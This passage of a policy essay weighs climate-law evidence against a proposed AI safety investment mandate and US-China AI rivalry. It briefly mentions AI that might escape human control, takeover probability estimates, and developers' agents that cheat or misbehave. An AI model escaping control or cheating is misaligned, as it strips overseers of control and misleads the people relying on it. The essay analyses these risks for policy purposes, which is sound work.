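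### Laws that required the investment itself

The Montreal Protocol and the car standards set results for companies to achieve, while several energy laws come closer to requiring spending. Since 2000, for example, Brazil has required electricity companies to spend about 1 percent of their revenue on research and energy efficiency. Brazil already got most of its electricity from dams, so it is hard to tell from national emissions figures what the money achieved.

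Better data come from American utilities, which many states have required to run programmes that help customers save electricity, funded through customers' bills. Toshi Arimura and colleagues estimated that spending between 1992 and 2006 reduced electricity use by 0.9 percent during those years and by 1.8 percent once they counted later savings. Each kilowatt-hour saved cost the utilities about 5 cents, less than many customers paid for electricity. The programmes were reasonable value, but their effect on total demand was small.

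Some required or publicly funded investments save much less energy than engineers predict. Meredith Fowlie, Michael Greenstone and Catherine Wolfram tested a large federal programme that pays for insulation and new heating equipment in the homes of poorer Americans. In a sample of about 30,000 households in Michigan, the predicted savings were more than three times the actual savings, and the work cost about twice as much as the saved energy was worth. The workers had installed real insulation, so misspent money does not explain the shortfall.

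Britain set its energy suppliers a target for the CO2 their efficiency work would save, and calculated the savings from each product using standard estimates. Between 2008 and 2012, the suppliers slightly exceeded a target of 293 million tonnes over the lifetime of the products. They did this partly by handing out about 300 million energy-saving light bulbs, many of which they posted to people who hadn't asked for them. Some of those bulbs were presumably never used. The government banned unsolicited mailings in 2010 and later stopped counting the bulbs toward the target.

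In practice, the British target rewarded companies for distributing approved products. It was nominally a target for results, but nobody measured the results in each home. Light bulbs were the cheapest way to earn credit, just as relabelling existing work as safety work would be the cheapest way for an AI developer to meet a safety quota.

American renewable energy quotas set a percentage, as many proposals for AI do. A state might require utilities to get 20 percent of their electricity from renewable sources, but utilities can often count wind farms and dams that already exist. After subtracting this existing supply, Michael Greenstone and Ishan Nath found that quotas required new renewable power equal to only 1.8 percent of electricity generation seven years after adoption, and 4.2 percent after twelve years. They also found that electricity prices rose substantially, although other researchers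 estimate much lower costs.

Stechemesser and colleagues' results for industry fit this pattern. Efficiency mandates accompanied large falls in emissions only when combined with other policies. The method would miss small improvements, so this doesn't prove that such mandates are useless alone. But the best results in climate policy come from prices, limits and combinations of policies, and premise 5 relies on those results to support a different kind of law.

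### Where emissions stood in late 2026

All of this effort has slowed the growth of emissions without clearly ending it. Each year, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares what countries have promised with what climate goals require. According to its October 2026 edition, summarised in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), emissions grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 percent a year since then. Emissions in 2025 were slightly lower than in 2024, but the difference was much smaller than the uncertainty in the figures.

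If emissions had kept growing at their pre-2015 rate, they would now be about 5 billion tonnes a year higher. Climate laws account for part of the difference, along with cheaper solar panels and slower economic growth.

Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that CO2 emissions from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4 percent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives an uncertainty range from a 1.5 percent fall to a 0.6 percent rise. Part of the fall is due to the conflict with Iran, which disrupted oil supplies. Total CO2 emissions will still rise, from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes, because of peat fires and damage to forests.

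In the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. UNEP now says the world will exceed 1.5°C by a significant margin, though it could still bring temperatures back down by 2100. The table compares the emissions cuts countries currently pledge with the cuts needed, all measured from 2025.

| | Cut by 2030 | Cut by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| National pledges, if countries keep them | 5–8% | 11–15% |
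| Needed for a good chance of staying below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C with the smallest possible overshoot | 18% | 45% |

Emissions would have to fall by 5.7 percent every year for ten years to achieve the last row, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a reprint of UNEP's summary. Each year's fall would be about as large as the one during the lockdowns, without a rebound.

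Existing policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and fully delivering the pledges would lower this only to 2.6°C, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) put warming under the pledges at 2.3 to 2.5°C.

### Laws that governments have withdrawn

A climate law can work only while it is in force. In February 2026, the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. That finding was the legal basis for limiting greenhouse gases from new vehicles, so the agency also repealed every such limit for cars and trucks. The EPA's *Final Rule* (2026) calls this the largest deregulatory action in US history and says it will save Americans more than $1.3 trillion.

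In September, the EPA then repealed most of the carbon standards for power stations that the Biden administration had set in 2024, and proposed to repeal the rest (EPA, 2026). The 2024 rules would have required some coal and gas plants to capture most of their CO2, but the main deadlines were in the 2030s, and the EPA repealed them before any plant had to install the equipment.

States and campaign groups have challenged both decisions. Steven Jones (2026) reports in *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* that the cases were still pending in November. If the challengers win, the limits could return, and a later government could strengthen them or try to remove them again. A carmaker planning a factory that will run for the next 20 years can't be sure which rules will apply, so it may wait to build.

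The United States has also weakened a law without repealing it. In 2025, Congress reduced the fine for missing fuel economy standards to zero, so companies had as much reason to skimp on fuel economy as if there were no law.

Other countries have also dropped climate laws. Australia introduced a carbon tax in 2012 and abolished it two years later. British Columbia ended its consumer carbon tax in April 2025, after 17 years, when Canada's federal government stopped requiring one. The province had returned most of the early revenue to residents by cutting other taxes, but drivers noticed the charge at the petrol pump more than the money they got back.

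Voters see the costs of a climate law quickly, while most of the benefits go to people in other countries or later decades. Voluntary pledges collapse for the same reason, so laws also face the problem in premise 2. A law moves the temptation to avoid those costs from the company to the government, which can resist for longer but may eventually give in.

### How laws can work while the total falls short

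A law succeeds if emissions are lower than they would have been without it, even if they still rise. Suppose a growing country's emissions would have risen from 100 to 120 units, and a carbon price keeps them 10.4 percent below that higher level. Emissions then rise to about 107.5 units.

Laws also cover only some emissions. The European Union's permit scheme applies to about 38 percent of emissions in the countries that use it, so cutting those by 7.3 percent would reduce the total by only about 2.8 percent. Worldwide, carbon prices cover a little over a quarter of emissions. Cutting those by 6.8 percent would lower the global total by about 1.9 percent, and emissions growth of 0.8 percent a year would cancel that reduction in less than two and a half years.

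Even the successes found by Stechemesser and colleagues reduced emissions by only 0.6 to 1.8 billion tonnes in total, or at most about 3 percent of what the world now emits in a year. Stechemesser and colleagues also calculated that if all 41 countries achieved an average-sized break in every sector before 2030, they would close 26 percent of the gap between pledges and climate goals as UNEP measured it in 2022. If every break matched the largest one seen so far in its sector, they would close 41 percent.

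Increases in emissions in some countries can outweigh cuts in others. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes a year, while 124 others added 7.2 billion. In 2026, emissions are set to fall by 1.5 percent in the European Union and rise by 4.4 percent in India. Most of the increases come from ordinary economic growth in poorer countries.

Some of it could be leakage, which happens when a regulated activity moves to places where the rule does not apply. A steel company facing a high carbon price in Europe, for example, might produce more of its steel elsewhere. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan found no evidence that the permit scheme had caused leakage in European manufacturing. But permits were cheap for most of the years they studied, and many factories received them free, so a stricter law might cause more leakage.

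The shortfall is poor evidence that climate laws don't work, because no law obliges the world as a whole to cut emissions. The Paris Agreement relies on each country to choose its own contribution. Players in the threshold games also tended to contribute too little when they didn't know exactly how much would prevent disaster. Global climate policy is still largely voluntary, and its results are similar to those of other voluntary programmes.

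Studies of single laws may also underestimate what those laws have done abroad. Germany began paying generous prices for solar power in 2000, which gave manufacturers a reason to expand. China then subsidised production on a much larger scale, and the price of solar panels fell by about 90 percent in the 2010s. A study that compares Germany with other countries doesn't count the panels those countries later bought as an effect of German subsidies. The comparison may even make the subsidies look less effective, because cheaper panels lowered emissions in the other countries too.

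Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two thirds of the growth in world energy demand, according to Global Carbon Budget. Half of the emissions they avoid are in China. This equipment is often the cheapest option, so many people and companies now buy it without a mandate or a sacrifice. Some of the most effective climate laws may be those that made clean technology cheap enough for other countries to adopt voluntarily.

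## Where AI differs from climate change, and what rival countries would do

Under Premise 5, AI developers are a kind of polluter. The comparison only partly fits, and a few of the differences would make a safety mandate easier to run than a climate law.

### Fewer polluters, but no tonne to count

The biggest difference in a mandate's favour is how few companies it would need to cover. Billions of people emit greenhouse gases by driving, farming or heating their homes, while perhaps a dozen companies build frontier AI, nearly all of them in the United States or China, so inspectors could visit every one. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues worry in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that describing AI safety as everyone's problem could make the leading developers less accountable for it.

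These few companies are much richer than the agencies that would inspect them. Chatham House, a British policy institute, notes that the UK government gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, less than major labs spend in a week.

A country that regulates AI also keeps more of the benefit than one that cuts carbon emissions. Most of the harm from a tonne of American CO2 falls on other countries, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill Americans too. Jones's break-even calculation counted only the lives of the people who pay for safety spending, so if that spending works well enough, a mandate could be worth its cost to the United States even if no other country copied it. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers may be a "privileged group", the economist Mancur Olson's term for parties that gain enough from a public good to provide it regardless of what others do.

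AI risk is much harder to measure than climate change. A tonne of CO2 does the same damage whoever emits it, and scientists can track the result with thermometers. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* points out that nobody can measure AI risk this way, and that progress on safety is hard to show to voters. A politician can open a wind farm, but has nothing similar to show for preventing a catastrophe.

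Safety work also overlaps with capability research, a problem that has no close equivalent in building wind farms. Lawmakers could limit a mandate to work that Blomquist and colleagues consider fairly easy to separate from capability research, such as shutdown mechanisms, access controls and incident response plans, but that would leave out much of the research that the mandate's supporters want.

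### Sudden losses and less time

Each tenth of a degree of warming does a bit more harm, so a climate law that misses its target still prevents some damage. *To Address AI Risks* says that many AI harms, such as spam and automated crime, also increase gradually, but that one big exception is the possibility that AI could escape human control at some unknown point. In that case, a mandate that brought developers most of the way to safety might achieve nothing. This strengthens the case for acting early, but makes it harder to decide how much safety investment to require, because a legislature that starts too low can't correct its mistake if nobody survives.

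Climate policy has also had decades to work. In 1975, solar panels cost about 400 times as much as they did in 2023, and governments could wait for the price to fall before requiring clean power. American carmakers met the limits of the 1970 clean air law about six years late. ChatGPT is four years old, so a similar delay could make an AI law irrelevant.

Regulatory delay does less damage in AI than in climate policy in one respect, because holding up a more dangerous AI model gives safety researchers time, while holding up a wind farm prolongs the use of coal. A clumsy AI law might therefore do some good by accident, though it would also delay useful products.

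### Missing substitutes and disagreement among experts

Clean technology eventually became cheap enough that people would buy it even if they didn't care about the climate. *To Address AI Risks* doubts that safe AI will ever have this advantage over unsafe AI. AI agents that rarely cheat are a partial exception, because customers want agents that don't cheat. But customers have less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

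In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren thinks progress on AI safety and climate change is held back mainly by a lack of political will rather than a lack of technical solutions. She quotes Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who says about 40 known measures, none of which seems very hard, would probably remove much of the danger of AI pursuing the wrong goals. If he is right, a law should require those measures and let companies find the cheapest way to take them. A spending mandate makes more sense if he is wrong, because a legislature can't require a solution that nobody has invented but can make companies look for one.

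Companies may need a mandate to adopt even known solutions. Many fail to install insulation that would save them money, because they don't know about it or don't want the bother, and *To Address AI Risks* suggests that economic incentives for AI safety may fail in the same way. Such failure is more likely among businesses that use AI than among frontier developers, who employ many of the world's AI safety experts.

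The same essay calls the cost of AI safety trivial next to the trillions of dollars needed to replace the world's energy system. That is probably true of testing and security, but a large compute quota would be expensive. Chatham House cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies will make $527 billion in capital investments in 2026. A quarter of that is about $130 billion, although not all of these companies' data centres serve frontier AI.

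Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that human emissions are warming the planet, but AI experts have no comparable consensus. Dahlgren cites two people in the field who put the chance of an AI takeover at 20 and 40 percent, while the physicist Max Tegmark puts the chance of losing control at over 90 percent if AI remains unregulated. Typical answers in surveys of AI researchers are much lower. This disagreement makes a mandate harder to pass and its size harder to defend, but legislators needn't wait for it to end. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole.

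### When the most careless developer matters most

The climate responds to the world's total emissions, so a cut has the same effect whoever makes it. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish this kind of public good from two others. In a "weakest link" problem, safety depends on the least careful party, as when a disease spreads from the one country that fails to detect it. In a "single best-shot" problem, one success is enough for everyone, as when a laboratory discovers a vaccine.

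AI safety has elements of both. Suppose four developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth has a 20 percent chance. If these risks are independent, the total risk is about 23 percent. A law that halves the risk at the four careful developers lowers the total only to about 22 percent, while halving it at the careless one lowers the total to less than 14 percent. If the careless developer is abroad, a national mandate will leave most of the risk in place.

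Research is closer to a best-shot problem. A method for detecting deception in AI models would work in any country, and foreign developers could adopt it for free. An American mandate could therefore reduce risk in China too, if developers published the methods it produced and others could afford to use them. This is a reason to include research and publication in a mandate, and it partly answers the complaint that one country's rules are useless unless other countries adopt them too.

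### How border charges and climate clubs limit leakage

Leakage can undo part of a national rule. If a carbon price cuts emissions at home by 100 tonnes but raises them abroad by 14, the leakage rate is 14 percent. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion found this average rate in 2014 when they combined 25 studies, most of them based on economic models. The average fell to 6 percent when governments also charged for the carbon in imports.

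The European Union began applying such a charge in 2026 to imports including steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser. If making a tonne of foreign steel releases two tonnes of CO2 and a European permit costs €75 per tonne of CO2, the importer will owe €150 once the charge is fully phased in, minus any carbon price the steelmaker has already paid at home. Foreign steelmakers then gain less by avoiding a carbon price, and their governments have a reason to introduce one and keep the money. The charge doesn't help European companies compete in other markets, because it applies only to imports.

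The economist William Nordhaus proposed a broader penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Club members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, whatever the goods' carbon content. In his model, agreements without penalties attracted few countries because each preferred to free-ride. A tariff of a few percent was enough to sustain a large club at a modest carbon price such as $25 a tonne. At $100 a tonne, far fewer countries joined, because paying the tariff was cheaper than cutting emissions.

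Nordhaus's result suggests that the penalty for staying out of an AI club would have to rise with the cost of following the club's safety rules. A country that believes advanced AI will decide its military future might accept a very high tariff rather than join.

### What an AI club could withhold

Developers could also escape a mandate by moving abroad, which Blomquist and colleagues call "regulatory flight". Moving a whole frontier developer would be difficult, because its staff, data centres and investors are mostly in one country. It would be easier for the company to train its next model in a foreign data centre, or for its customers to switch to a foreign rival. If the work went to a much more careless company, leakage could exceed 100 percent, meaning that risk would rise abroad by more than it fell at home.

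Restricting access to customers is the closest counterpart to a border charge. The EU's AI Act already applies to foreign developers who sell models in Europe. A club of countries could go further and admit only models from developers that meet its minimum for safety investment. But inspectors can't tell from a finished model how much its developer spent on safety, whereas they can weigh steel at a port. A sales ban also wouldn't stop the developer from using the model internally, and would be hard to enforce against a model that anyone can download.

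Advanced chips give the club more leverage because so few companies can make them. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, but a club needs an entry condition as well as a penalty, and China can't escape these restrictions by adopting safety rules. In a post about what the world might look like in 2028, Anthropic argues that tighter export controls would also improve the United States' chances of engaging China on safety. That is plausible if a weaker China sees talks as its best option, but China might instead conclude that the talks are meant to keep it behind.

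Restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have also reached China despite the controls, according to data in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). In November, the US Commerce Department acted to restrict Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. Chip controls will also become less effective as China learns to make better chips. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology and enforcing the controls strictly, and expects something in between.

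In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) proposes something closer to Nordhaus's tariff. He argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should offer a mutual slowdown and be ready to threaten trade restrictions if China refuses. But Nordhaus's club relies on many members acting against one outsider, whereas a trade war between the two largest economies would hurt both. China could also retaliate by limiting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

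### Whether a mandate would hand China the lead

The most common objection to an American mandate is that China would overtake the United States. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* says most states worry more about regulating AI too much than too little, because strict rules might drive innovation elsewhere.

The cost of a safety law depends on what it requires. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarizes him as arguing that safety regulations would add at most 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training a model. A country with a tenfold lead could easily bear that cost, but the estimate doesn't cover quotas that take a quarter of a company's chips.

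In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) considers a much larger sacrifice: running AI research below its maximum speed, for example by capping its computing power, while continuing to sell AI. He assumes that slowing down is a good idea for safety and asks only whether the United States could do it without losing its advantage. He thinks it could, because its real advantage is a ninefold lead in computing power, which would take years to close, rather than its lead of a few months in research.

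He argues that going slower may lose little time, since accidents already cause delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A slower pace would also give American labs time to protect their models from spies, who could otherwise help a rival erase their lead overnight.

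Parrack estimates that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. These figures imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. The table applies that relationship to several proposed rules. It assumes that each lab would otherwise use half its computing power for capability research, that the Chinese lab faces no rule, and that the American lab currently spends 5 percent on safety.

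| Rule for the American lab | Its capability compute, relative to the Chinese lab's | Its research speed, relative to the Chinese lab's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| At least 25% for safety, taken evenly from other uses | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| At most 15% for capability research | 1.05 times | About equal |
| At least 25% for safety and 70% for customers | 0.35 times | 0.6 times |

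The American lab would therefore slow by about a tenth under a safety mandate alone and would still pull further ahead. The cap proposed by Larsen and Dean would slow it to the Chinese lab's speed, leaving its existing lead unchanged. Under the strictest rule, suggested by Lifland and colleagues, the Chinese lab would close a four-month gap in about ten months. The objection about China is thus weak against a spending mandate but serious against the tightest limits on capability research.

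Parrack lists three objections to his own argument. The first is that China might pool its computing power while American companies continue to compete. If four equal American labs split a total nine times China's, each would have only 2.25 times as much computing power as a single Chinese project, and its research would be about 1.5 times as fast. The second is that export controls might fail while the United States was slowing down. According to Strange Loop Canon's summary, Alexander thinks the American advantage could be anywhere from 1.7 to 30 times depending on chip policy, which matters far more than the effect of safety rules. The third is that the United States might misjudge its position and lose the lead by accident. A regulator that could relax the limits quickly would reduce this danger, but companies would then have a reason to exaggerate China's progress.

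How fast China develops AI may also depend on how fast America does. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they gain from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Lifland and colleagues argue that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, because its companies would have weaker American models to copy. This is the reverse of ordinary leakage, since a rule at home would reduce the regulated activity abroad. Nobody has established how large the effect is, and it would shrink if Chinese companies caught up, because they would no longer have better models to copy.

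The consequences of a Chinese lead are also unclear. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military dominance without matching strength in manufacturing, energy and alliances. According to an essay in Lawfare, AI has no finish line like the Moon landing, and weapons technology developed in one country has usually spread to others. These arguments make a temporary slowdown less frightening. They are weaker if AI soon improves itself rapidly, because a small lead could then grow into a large one.

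### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither measure limits what a developer may build or requires any safety investment. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical. The White House text calls the technology "super intelligence" and says the next exchange would take place "by" November, while the Chinese text calls it AI and says "in" November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes the same two measures.

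After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how this would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety, but Trump gave no details of it.

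Trump and Xi still disagreed in public about regulation. Trump warned in Shenzhen that it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's position is consistent with China's earlier ones. China signed a joint declaration on AI risk at the UK's Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and in 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. These statements require little of China, and none commits it to let foreigners check what its developers do.

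Verifying compliance is probably the hardest part of an agreement between rival countries. Chatham House says China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods, and that the United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. A shared spending mandate would be especially hard to verify, because inspectors need much more access to check how a company divides its chips than to count them. IFP recommends using the new dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare verification methods, which is a realistic first step. Chatham House thinks lasting rules may come only after a crisis.

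### The climate precedents that fit best and worst

The Montreal Protocol is the closest precedent for AI. It also dealt with an industry of a few companies, and its trade rules combined a penalty with a way to avoid it, as an AI club's rules would need to. But AI has no counterpart to the treaty's main strengths, which were the substitute chemicals and the air samples that revealed cheating. The 1970 US Clean Air Act is a better precedent for requiring technology that doesn't exist yet, since it made carmakers develop what they said they couldn't build. However, its inspectors could check compliance by measuring exhaust, and AI has no equivalent test.

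*To Address AI Risks* suggests that limits on nuclear weapons may be a better model for AI than climate policy, because countries can't rely on the safe option becoming the cheaper one. Just Security proposes an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites, but concedes that nuclear materials are much easier to define than AI and that governments created the nuclear agency with Hiroshima fresh in their minds.

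Carbon pricing is the climate policy that fits AI worst. It charges the same amount for every tonne so that the cheapest cuts happen first, which makes sense only if every tonne does equal harm and someone can count it. A tax on AI chips would charge as much for a chip that schedules hospital appointments as for one that trains a dangerous model. A carbon price also lets any company keep polluting if it pays, which is tolerable as long as total emissions fall. With AI, the one company that chose to pay could cause the catastrophe. This weakens premise 5, because carbon pricing is also the climate policy whose results have been measured most carefully.
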